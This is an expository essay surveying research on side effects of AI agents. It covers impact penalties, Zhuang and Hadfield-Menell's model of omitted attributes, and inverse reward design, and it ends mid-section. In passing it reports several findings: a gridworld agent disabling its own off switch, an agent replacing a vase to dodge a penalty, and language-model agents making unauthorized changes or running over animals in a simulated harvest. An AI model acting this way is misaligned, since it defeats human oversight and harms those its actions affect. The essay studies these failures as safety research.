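# Risk aversion toward features the designer never considered, under uncertainty about the true objective

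## What a stated objective leaves out

Designers usually give an AI agent its task as a reward to maximize. The agent gains reward for some outcomes, loses it for others, and looks for the course of action with the highest total. The reward almost never covers everything the designer cares about, and the agent has no guidance on the rest. One family of methods tries to address this by having the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. The agent considers many objectives the designer might have had in mind and avoids outcomes that would be very bad under even one of them.

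*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to drive to a target. Alice, an engineer, expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward that favors a quick arrival and discourages driving on grass, tests the robot on that kind of terrain, and finds no problems. Then she sends it somewhere with lava on the direct line to the target. Her reward has no term for lava, so the robot takes the direct line because it is the shortest, and burns.

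### The missing term

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, the robot's position on a grid of terrain squares), a set of actions (a move in one of four directions), and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the robot acts. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The robot's trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through.

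A feature is a measurable aspect of a state or trajectory that the reward can depend on, such as the number of steps on grass. In the lava story, the reward is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of the feature counts along the trajectory.

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, φ₁(ξ) is the count for feature 1, and w₁ is its weight. Robotics researchers still use this form. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, for example, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) learn the weights of such a sum from human demonstrations.

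Suppose Alice awards 10 points for reaching the target, takes off 1 for every step, and takes off 1 more for every step on grass. The straight route has six steps, three of them over lava, and scores 10 − 6 = 4. A detour of nine steps on dirt scores 10 − 9 = 1, so the robot takes the straight route. If Alice had thought of lava, she might have taken off 100 more for every step on it. The straight route would then have scored 10 − 6 − 300 = −296, and the detour would still have scored 1.

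The stated objective, which much of the literature calls the proxy, is the reward Alice wrote. The true objective is the reward that would express what she wants, including the −100 for lava, and the agent never sees it. The design environment is the lava-free ground Alice had in mind, and the deployment environment is where the robot drives. Lava is an unmodeled feature because it matters to the true objective but Alice did not consider it when she wrote the stated one.

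More testing in the same environment would not have helped the designer. It contained no lava, so the lava count is zero on every trajectory and the weight on lava has no effect on the score. The stated objective therefore gives the same score as the true one on every route she could have tried, as does an objective that gives lava a weight of +100.

Leaving a feature out of the objective has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. An agent that ranks routes by their totals will then accept any amount of that feature for the smallest gain in a feature with a nonzero weight. The robot above crosses three squares of lava to save three steps, and it would also have crossed them to save one step.

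### Side effects

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) turned this observation into a research problem they called negative side effects. They described a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its way. They wrote that an objective focused on one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would then need others for shorting out an electrical socket, damaging the walls, and more harms than anyone could list.

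A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the stated objective does not mention. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that breaks a vase on its way across a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is a side effect, because the agent could have walked around it.

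The definition of a side effect does not require it to be bad, and Amodei and colleagues noted that there is no need to avoid one that everybody likes. They still expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, and an arbitrary change is more likely to make it worse than better. The harm also varies in degree. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that a robot that knocks over a vase leaves things worse than if nobody had deployed it, but does not cause a catastrophe. They reserve that word for agents that undo much of what past human activity has built.

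Designers also forget things partly because people have already arranged the world to their liking. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that preferences are easy to overlook when the surroundings already satisfy them. For example, nobody thinks to mention a vase that has stood unbroken for years. A reward has to cover both what the agent should do and the much larger range of things it should not do. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, relate this to the frame problem in logic-based AI, where fully describing an action requires specifying everything it leaves unchanged. Designers usually patch the reward after each bad surprise, but this does not address surprises that have not happened yet.

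The omission can become more dangerous as agents become more capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify, so every agent pursues an approximation of them. They prove that, under stated conditions, simple or random behavior is safe and catastrophe results from competence. The lava robot is a small example, since the better it plans, the more reliably it finds the shortcut.

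Less dramatic cases occur in office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with an explicit list of the changes the user has authorized. An agent asked to cancel one meeting in a recurring series, for example, might cancel the whole series. Of 2,211 runs by 11 language models, 15.2 percent included an unauthorized change. Among the runs that met the user's goal, the rate was 12.8 percent. Ambiguous requests account for much of both figures, because on those the benchmark counts any change the agent makes before asking a clarifying question as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1 percent of the successful runs went beyond what the user had allowed. The models tested, which include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are a generation behind the newest.

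Language models may not fill in the terms an objective leaves out, even though they have read a great deal about what people care about. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine models in charge of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used a little extra fuel. Under a briefing that scored only crops and teamwork, the eight models with usable results ran over between 85 and 100 percent of the animals they met. When the briefing added "morality" as a third, undefined criterion, five of the six reasoning models in the comparison dropped below 6 percent, while the two models without reasoning barely changed. The prompt did more than leave animals out of the score, since it also stated that driving over one carried no penalty. Even so, most of the reasoning models could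 evidently work out that animals matter, but they mostly acted on this only when the objective mentioned morality.

### How a feature can go unconsidered

The phrase "never considered" covers cases of very different difficulty, and they come in roughly three grades.

The mildest case is the unvaried feature, for which the agent already has an indicator, but one that never changed in the design environment. In the simplest version of the lava experiment, the robot carries a lava sensor that reads zero on every square Alice tests. The robot can work out from this that the sensor's weight could be anything. A similar uncertainty arises when people teach by demonstration. In an example from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), someone shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup, concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and lets it pass at varying distances from a laptop. The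 robot cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the person does not mind about the laptop or had no attention to spare for it. Merker and colleagues sort a robot's features into well-taught, underspecified and irrelevant ones, so that the robot can ask about the underspecified ones. In both papers the robot starts with a list of candidate features, which in the coffee example includes distance to the laptop before anyone teaches the robot anything.

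A latent feature has no indicator of its own and shows up only indirectly, in raw observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also built a version with latent features. Each square gives the robot 50 numbers, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose center and spread depend on the terrain. In one variant, the designer fits a linear reward to the numbers from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The examples include no lava, so the reward gives lava an arbitrary score rather than a neutral one, and may even make it attractive. But lava produces different readings from the other terrains, so other sets of 50 weights can fit the familiar terrains about as well and score lava very low. An agent that treats those weights as plausible has a reason to avoid lava.

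The hardest omission to handle is a feature that no setting of the agent's weights can capture. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their own method would probably fail if the robot recorded terrain only as red, green and blue values. The three weights would have to produce sensible scores for dirt, grass and target, which leaves little or no freedom to score lava correctly. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) describe a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to carry cups closer to the table. None of the objectives available to the robot depends on distance from the table, so it treats the push as evidence about the features it does have. Bobu and colleagues argue that keeping a probability distribution over objectives does not help, because such methods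 infer which hypothesis is right without checking whether any of them is. They include inverse reward design, which infers a distribution over true objectives from a stated one, among the methods with this weakness.

A method can therefore handle an unvaried feature but fail on one that the agent's representation cannot express. A cautious agent avoids lava because at least one objective it considers penalizes lava. If its representation cannot distinguish lava from harmless ground, none of those objectives can penalize lava specifically, and the agent drives across as readily as it would without caution. Such gaps may well be normal outside gridworlds. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) concludes that a robot's representation will differ from the human's "more often than not". Using the full raw observations instead is difficult, because learning a reliable reward from them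 takes a massive amount of varied data.

### Counting, weighing, or fearing the worst

One way researchers have tried to make an agent careful about what its objective omits is a value-neutral penalty, which penalizes the agent for destroying options regardless of whether people want them. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 penalty, for instance, averages the loss of access over all states, weighting each equally. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) instead penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals, which can be random. With these penalties, designers don't have to list everything the agent should avoid breaking, but they can penalize a change people would welcome as much as one they would hate.

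A value-weighted penalty weights each lost option by how much people care about it. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) does this with a set of possible value functions, each of which gives the total future reward obtainable from every state under some reward function and some way of acting. It adds up their values, weighted by probability. The agent can then protect what matters without protecting everything else if the weights are right, but there is little reason to expect them to be right for a feature nobody considered.

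Shah and colleagues found both faults in their gridworlds. In one, a toy train stops unless the robot fetches it a battery. A penalty on lost reachability counts the used battery as damage, so when the stated objective omits the train, the robot lets the train run down. Their own method infers what people want from the state in which they left a room, and a robot using it fetches the battery. In another room, a vase stands far from any path the occupant would sensibly have taken. Given the occupant's starting point, the method infers a weight near zero for the vase, and the robot breaks it. With the reachability penalty, the robot leaves the vase intact.

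An agent that is pessimistic over candidate value functions ignores their weights and judges an outcome by the lowest value that any candidate assigns to it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also define this variant and suggest it for avoiding rare disasters.

Pessimism over a set of candidate objectives appears to be a middle course between a value-neutral penalty and a value-weighted one. The agent is not penalized for losing an option that no candidate values, as it would be under a value-neutral penalty. It also doesn't need to know which candidate is right, which a value-weighted penalty in effect requires. But pessimism may only replace the faults of the other two with its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Much depends on who chooses the candidates and which ones they include. If the set is wide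 enough, almost any action will score badly under some candidate. If it is too narrow, it will leave out the lava, just as the stated objective did.

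## Penalties on change: freezing, counting and weighing what is lost

An agent has no reason to damage a feature merely because its objective omits it, but scarcity can give it one. When the things people care about draw on the same money, space or attention, the agent can increase those in its objective at the expense of the rest. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this competition mathematically and prove when it must lead to a bad outcome.

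### Why omitted attributes run down

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each feature, or attribute, that a person cares about. The person's utility, which is the true objective, rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint separates possible states from impossible ones, and every attribute uses up some of the available resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the robot a stated objective that includes only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, to raise the stated objective as high as possible.

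Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents the user's limited attention and the limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers mention only revenue and engagement. These designers thought of well-being but could not measure it. The mathematics is the same for an attribute they never considered.

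Suppose no attribute can go below 0 and the system starts at (1, 3, 6, 6), with little revenue and plenty of diversity and well-being. Utility is 16. The squares total 82, which leaves some slack. The table shows an agent maximizing revenue plus engagement. It first uses up the slack, then takes equally from diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated objective | Utility |
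|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Slack gone | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Near the end | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent first raises utility to 20, the highest total the constraint permits, but then lowers it by continuing to move resources out of diversity and well-being. Over the last stretch, the stated objective gains about 0.14 while utility drops by nearly 1.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted utility for their own version of the example and found that it eventually fell below its starting level for every pair of attributes the designers might have mentioned.

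Their Theorem 1 explains the zeros in the last row. If the optimization converges to a state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute, so the stated objective would not yet be at its maximum.

A floor may be tolerable, and in this example the designers' utility ends less than 2 below where it began. But by Theorem 2, if a certain condition holds, full optimization brings utility down to any given level or lower when the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This is true whatever algorithm the robot uses and whichever attributes the designer mentioned.

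The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact. Here, compact means closed and bounded, so a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The proof uses compactness to find the state with the highest stated score among those with at least the chosen utility. From there, the robot can always raise that score by reducing an unmentioned attribute a little further, provided the floor permits it. A robot that maximizes the stated objective must therefore leave the set of acceptable states.

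The condition fails, for example, when there are two attributes and both utility and resource use equal the sum of those attributes. The robot could then move a million units from one attribute to the other without changing utility. The set of acceptable states is unbounded, and draining an attribute need not harm anyone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more intuitive test for the condition. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, relative to the resources needed to provide that increase. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows. Such diminishing returns are common. The model's more demanding assumptions are that all the attributes compete for one pool of resources and that the robot never stops optimizing. The theorem therefore does not cover attributes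 that rise together, or an agent that stops at a good enough score.

### Holding everything else still

If the harm comes from depleting the unmentioned attributes, an obvious remedy is to freeze them. Proposition 2 shows that this works wherever freezing is possible, provided the stated objective assigns the mentioned attributes the same value the person would, given the levels at which the others are frozen. Any gain on the stated objective is then an equal gain in utility, because the other attributes have not changed. In the example, the agent stops at the second row of the table, where the stated objective and utility have both risen by about 3.5.

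That is half a point short of the best possible state. The robot can reach that state if the person mentions a new pair of attributes in each round, the most and the least sensitive, and the robot freezes the others. Starting from the second row, a round with revenue and diversity brings both to 5. A round with engagement and well-being then brings those two to 5 as well, and utility reaches 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to an optimum when utility is concave and the constraint is convex.

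They also considered a person who cannot freeze anything but can check on the robot at regular intervals and replace its objective or switch it off. If the person plans for the worst way the robot might behave, the best policy is to switch it off at once, for a gain of zero (Proposition 3). In the worst case, the robot slightly increases an attribute included in its objective while destroying a huge amount of one that was left out. This still raises its stated objective, so running it for any length of time can end in a loss. Planning for the worst makes the robot useless here because nothing limits how bad the worst case can be.

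Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell called this result unsatisfying and added a limit. They call a robot efficient if it gives up some of an unmentioned attribute only when a mentioned one receives the resources. If the objective mentions the J attributes with the highest sensitivity in the current state, any sufficiently small efficient step that raises the stated objective also raises utility. At the start of the example, those attributes are revenue and engagement, because they are the scarcest. The guarantee holds only near the current state, so the person must update the objective before the robot has gone far, and the robot must change the world slowly relative to how fast the person can react.

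Freezing is harder in practice than in the model. Designers cannot tell a robot to hold constant an attribute they never thought of, and a robot that had to hold everything constant could not cross a room. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the idea to remain difficult to implement robustly, since the set of attributes to protect is presumably large and unknown.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to define low impact in general, without needing a list of features to protect. They wanted even a powerful AI with a simple or dangerous goal to leave most of the world as it was. They measured impact against the world as it would have been if nobody had ever turned the AI on. Later researchers kept this comparison but replaced difference in general with a more specific measure, the loss of options.

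### Counting lost options

A penalty of this kind changes the agent's reward at each step to

stated reward − β · d(s; s′)

where s is the state the agent has brought about and s′ is a baseline state, which represents what would have happened otherwise. The deviation measure d says how far s departs from s′, and β sets how much that matters. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban because a penalty allows trade-offs. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase but still breaks the eggs for an omelette.

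The simplest deviation measure is unreachability, which depends on how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the best route takes, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Unreachability is

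d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

An action that makes return impossible receives the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has already broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without further penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability avoids this by averaging the loss of access over every state x:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. If a room has three vases and a state records only which of them are whole, there are eight states, and the agent can reach all of them from the intact room. With γ set to 1, breaking one vase puts four states out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2. Breaking two raises the penalty to 3/4, and breaking all three raises it to 7/8. The unreachability penalty, with the intact room as the baseline, is 1 in all three cases.

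Attainable utility preservation replaces states with auxiliary goals, in the form of reward functions that the designer supplies. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the agent's reward for taking action a in state s as

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the stated reward, n is the number of auxiliary rewards, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect under auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then acted to maximize that reward. λ sets the strength of the penalty and plays the same role as β.

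The auxiliary set does not have to contain the true objective. Turner and colleagues hope that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue a wide range of goals will also keep its ability to pursue the true one. The designers could then correct a faulty objective later and still get most of what they wanted.

Actions that are easy to undo incur small penalties. Suppose the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, the total reward the agent can attain differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.97 and k is ten, the limit is about 8.8. For changes the agent cannot undo, the difference can be as large as 33.

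Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are both cases of a general form that Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Each x is a source of value, Vₓ(s) is how much of that value the agent can attain from state s, wₓ is x's weight in the sum, and f turns a difference into a penalty. In relative reachability, the sources are states to reach, and f penalizes only decreases. In attainable utility preservation, they are reward functions to satisfy, and f is the absolute value, so it also penalizes gains in the agent's abilities. Both methods weight every source equally.

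Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argued that lost options should matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place after it finishes the current task. An agent that has broken a vase, for example, cannot later put flowers in it. They model the future task as reaching a goal state drawn at random, with every state equally likely. The weight wₓ is then the probability that somebody will want x. A penalty on irreversibility alone is the special case where the only possible future task is to put everything back as it was.

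On this view, a value-neutral penalty still assumes that people are equally likely to want any state. The effect of that assumption depends on how the designer divides up the world. In the three-vase room, the penalty for breaking the first vase is 1/2 and the extra penalty for breaking the last is 1/8, because each breakage halves the number of arrangements left to lose. If the designer instead used three sources of value, one for each vase being whole, the penalty for breaking each vase would be 1/3. This would protect the last vase much more, though neither choice explicitly draws on human preferences.

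### The baseline state

The baseline determines which losses are attributed to the agent. If it is the starting state, the penalty covers every irreversible change, including those made by others. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld with a sushi dish on a conveyor belt and a hungry person at its end. Under relative reachability with this baseline, an agent with an unrelated task takes the sushi off the belt, because earlier states would become unreachable if the person ate it.

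The penalty can instead compare the current state with a world where the agent did nothing from the start. This removes that incentive but can create another. In a second gridworld, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. The vase breaks in the world where the agent did nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

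Both problems disappear if the baseline is what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action. But this stepwise baseline ignores some harm the agent has already set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with inaction from the start.

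Doing nothing may not be safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. If an agent's effects are measured against that crash, the agent has little reason to be careful about anything else.

### What the penalties do in practice

Krakovna and colleagues tested the deviation measures in a gridworld called Box. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses 1 point per move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still move it later. The researchers scaled the results so that the corner route scores 0 and the longer route scores 1, and averaged them over 20 runs.

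An agent with no penalty scored 0, and so did one with the unreachability penalty, whichever baseline it used. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1. After either push, the agent is on the far side of the box and can't return to the starting state. The unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum for both routes, and the agent has no reason to prefer one. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because the agent can then no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere.

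These scores show each measure at its best setting. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance function hidden from the agent. This function encodes what the designer wants, so a designer who has forgotten a feature has no such function to tune β against. The failure of unreachability is the firmer result, because no value of β prevented it.

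They also compared penalizing only losses with penalizing every change, using an inaction baseline, in a gridworld where the agent can disable its own off switch. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch when γ was below 1 and, with relative reachability, also when γ was 1. Agents penalized for gains as well did not disable it. However, an agent penalized for gains may also hold back from improvements people would welcome.

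Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved attainable utility preservation to a much larger setting, a game called SafeLife. Its cells live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, and small disturbances can spread chaotically. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. A separate side-effect score records how much it disturbs green patterns along the way, but this score does not enter the reward, and the agent was not told that green patterns mattered. The penalty used a single auxiliary reward, the output of a small neural network trained on 100,000 frames of random exploration.

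In the one task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent earned 111 percent as much reward and caused 39 percent as many side effects as the same learning algorithm without a penalty. In an easier building task, it caused 28 percent as many side effects. The penalty helped less elsewhere, cutting side effects by only a quarter in a removal task. In a building task with more green cells, the agent caused 63 percent as many side effects as the algorithm without a penalty, but also earned less reward.

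Turner and colleagues also ran an agent that was penalized for any difference from the starting state, a penalty that comes close to freezing everything. Where nothing moved by itself, the agent avoided side effects well, often better than attainable utility preservation did, though it earned less reward. Once cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned no reward. In a world that changes by itself, penalizing lost ability therefore has a practical advantage over penalizing change.

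It is less clear why a single auxiliary reward works. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of most reward functions at once, so a penalty based on almost any one of them will reflect the damage. But then adding more should help, or at least do no harm, and Turner and colleagues don't explain why the agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards performed poorly.

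Choosing the strength of the penalty, λ, is a problem for all these methods. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when λ was high enough. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single step down can take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm, because the range of useful values may be very narrow. In a September 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said that even if researchers got the measure right, competing firms would be under pressure to allow their systems a little more impact each time, and he expected somebody to go too far.

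### Should the weights be equal?

Turner originally wanted a measure that did not depend on anyone having captured human values. Designers need a penalty most when they have failed to specify what they want. A penalty that relies on a learned model of human preferences is likely to fail in the same cases as the objective it is supposed to back up. A measure that reliably distinguished good changes from bad ones would also make the rest of the objective redundant, because the designer could tell the agent to bring about the good ones.

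Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argues that a measure cannot ignore human values, rule out every catastrophe and still leave the agent able to do useful work. Any two of these are easy to get. For example, a penalty so large that the agent always prefers to do nothing achieves the first two. To show why values matter, he imagines that people had cared enormously about staying better than machines at board games. A program that won at Go would then have been a catastrophe, although it would have changed very little in the physical world.

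Turner replied that human goals are rarely like the Go example. People could shut the program down and still play, whereas a real catastrophe destroys the ability to achieve many different goals. If he is right, a neutral measure could catch the worst outcomes without any knowledge of what people value. Krakovna nonetheless sided with Shah, saying in a May 2021 interview with AXRP that it was probably impossible to build a measure that was both value-agnostic and useful in the way people want.

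*Reversible changes* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019) made the argument more concrete with an example. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and the fastest way is to kick a bucket of water standing at the edge into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. If people want only some water in a bucket, the robot can undo the change by refilling it from the pool. If somebody mixed the salts carefully for an industrial process, undoing the change will take a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, nothing can restore it.

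The robot's movements and the physical result are the same in all three cases. Whether the kick is harmless or terrible depends only on what people care about, so Armstrong concludes that a measure of irreversibility must include some part of human preferences.

Turner thought the example rested on a wrong assumption about what an impact measure is for. Attainable utility preservation is meant to stop the agent from taking away people's power to get what they want, not to work out what it means for people to be minimally affected. He added that a reasonably far-sighted agent would walk around the bucket anyway, since kicking it changes the attainable value of most goals, and that walking around it carries no real risk.

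Armstrong replied that the robot sometimes has to kick the bucket or do something equivalent. Practically any action does huge and irreparable harm according to some utility function, so an agent that refused all such actions would refuse to act. This is also the most serious difficulty for an agent that is pessimistic over a wide set of candidate objectives. A value-neutral penalty at least averages over its sources of value, so one extreme source cannot rule out an action by itself.

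Another commenter, michaelcohen, defended neutrality on different grounds. Most goals do not depend on which atoms are in the bucket, so the loss to them is roughly the cost of preparing the same mixture again. An agent using attainable utility preservation should then be more careful with an expensive mixture than with a cheap one, even without information about human preferences. This seems a good answer for the industrial water, but it does not help with the bath water, which would be cheap to imitate and matters only because of whose it was.

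Krakovna restated the objection without the physics of reversibility, saying that a value-agnostic measure cannot distinguish a bucket somebody treasures from one nobody wants. Armstrong and Turner both praised the summary, though Turner said there was a deeper disagreement about what needed to be done. Krakovna also pointed out that the strength of the penalty can convey some of the information about how much the bucket matters. If the robot is crossing the pool to put out a fire, the designer can set a low penalty so that the robot will kick the bucket if it must. This sets the bucket's importance relative to the task, but not relative to other things the robot might knock over on the way.

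Lindner and colleagues give an example in which no penalty strength works. An AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one process makes 10 kilograms of poison and another makes 15 kilograms of oxygen for the same output, any positive penalty on mass favors the poison, and a large enough one shuts the plant down. With a weight of 1 per kilogram on poison and 0 on oxygen, the agent would choose the oxygen. Unequal weights can also allow good side effects. In another of their examples, the plant finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide, which a penalty on every change would discourage.

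Turner came to accept part of this. In a comment on Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (posted as Vika, 2020), he distinguished two purposes of an impact measure. One is to stop very capable agents from seizing power, which he considered more important and thought possible without information about what things mean to people. The other is to avoid ordinary side effects, such as running over ten cats rather than two pigeons. He agreed that fully solving this second problem would require that information. Some harms also happen too far from the agent to affect its own options, so it could break a vase on the other side of the planet without being penalized.

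The vase and the lava are ordinary side effects in this sense, so a neutral penalty is at best a partial defense against unmodeled features. It can protect a feature nobody considered if damaging that feature also reduces the agent's options, as happened with the green patterns in SafeLife. Otherwise it gives no protection, however much people care about the feature.

In their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues had already suggested remedying this by giving each state its own weight and learning the weights from human feedback. People value access to some states far more than to others, and the general formula allows for this. Krakovna later proposed learning the weights from the way people have already arranged the world, which would require less explicit human input. She was not certain this would be easier than learning human values outright, but one advantage she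 saw was that the part of the reward that encourages low impact would be separate from the rest, and so easier for people to interpret.

Armstrong expects it to be easier, because low impact depends on only some of a person's values. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, he argues that people of all political and moral views would tell a robot not to smash vases needlessly and not to worry about air convection currents. A designer can use that agreement without settling whose values are right.

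Such agreement covers only the things people think to mention or have visibly arranged. Feedback about vases gives no direct information about lava. Lindner and colleagues regard how to specify these values as an open problem, and note that specifying them can lead to the same mistakes as writing the reward. A designer who distrusts any single set of weights can keep several and use the worst case among them instead of the weighted sum. The designer then has to decide which sets to keep, and the stated objective, though incomplete, provides some evidence for that choice.

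## Reading the stated objective as evidence

An agent that keeps several candidate objectives needs a way to decide which to take seriously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed starting from the reward the designer wrote and working out which true objectives could have led her to write it, given the environment she had in mind. They call this inference inverse reward design.

### The design problem and its inverse

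Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from the reward design problem, which Satinder Singh and colleagues had formalized. It has four parts: the true objective, a model of the design environment, the set of rewards the designer could write, and a model of how the robot would behave under each. The designer wants the reward that produces the behavior scoring highest on the true objective. Singh's group had studied robots of limited ability, which sometimes do better with a reward that differs from the true objective, whereas in inverse reward design the designer has limited ability.

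The robot has to infer Alice's true objective from the reward she wrote, the design environment, the other rewards she could have written and how it would have behaved under them. This inverse problem resembles inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing, except that here the robot observes a written reward.

The two problems are linked by the assumption that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it produces truly good behavior in the design environment. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, explain why this is plausible. Designers usually try a reward, look at what the robot does and revise, so the reward they end up with probably works where they tested it but may not work anywhere else.

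### From one reward to many

Let u be the weights in the reward Alice writes, and w the weights in some candidate for her true objective. Write φ(u) for the average feature counts when the robot pursues u in the design environment. The weighted sum w·φ(u) is then the value of that behavior if w is what Alice really wants. The model gives the probability that she writes u as

P(u | w) = exp(β w·φ(u)) / Z(w)

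The parameter β represents how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be. At β = 0 she is equally likely to write any reward, and when β is large she almost always writes one of the best. The normalizing constant Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the sum of exp(β w·φ(u′)) over every reward u′ she could have written.

Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each true objective:

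P(w | u) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(u)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gives w before it sees Alice's reward. The result, P(w | u), is the posterior.

Suppose the design environment has two routes to the target, four steps on grass or six steps on dirt. Alice can write one of two rewards. Both give 10 points for reaching the target and subtract 1 per step, but one also subtracts another point for each step on grass. With the grass penalty, the grass route scores 2 and the dirt route scores 4, so the robot takes the dirt route. Without it, the grass route scores 6, so the robot takes the grass route. Alice writes the reward with the penalty.

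The robot considers two possible true objectives, with the same weights as these two rewards. If Alice dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth 4 to her and the grass route 2. With β = 1, the probability that she includes the penalty is e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 0.88. If she does not mind grass, the probability is e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁶), or 0.12. If the robot starts from even odds and sees that she included the penalty, it becomes 88 percent sure that she dislikes grass. With β = 0.1 it would be only 55 percent sure, and with β = 5 it would be practically certain.

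Alice's weights affect the robot's conclusion only through the behavior they produce. If she could also have written a penalty of 50 per step on grass, the robot would have taken the same dirt route under it and drawn the same conclusion. The robot therefore learns little beyond what the route reveals about how much she dislikes grass compared with other things.

### Approximating the normalizing constant

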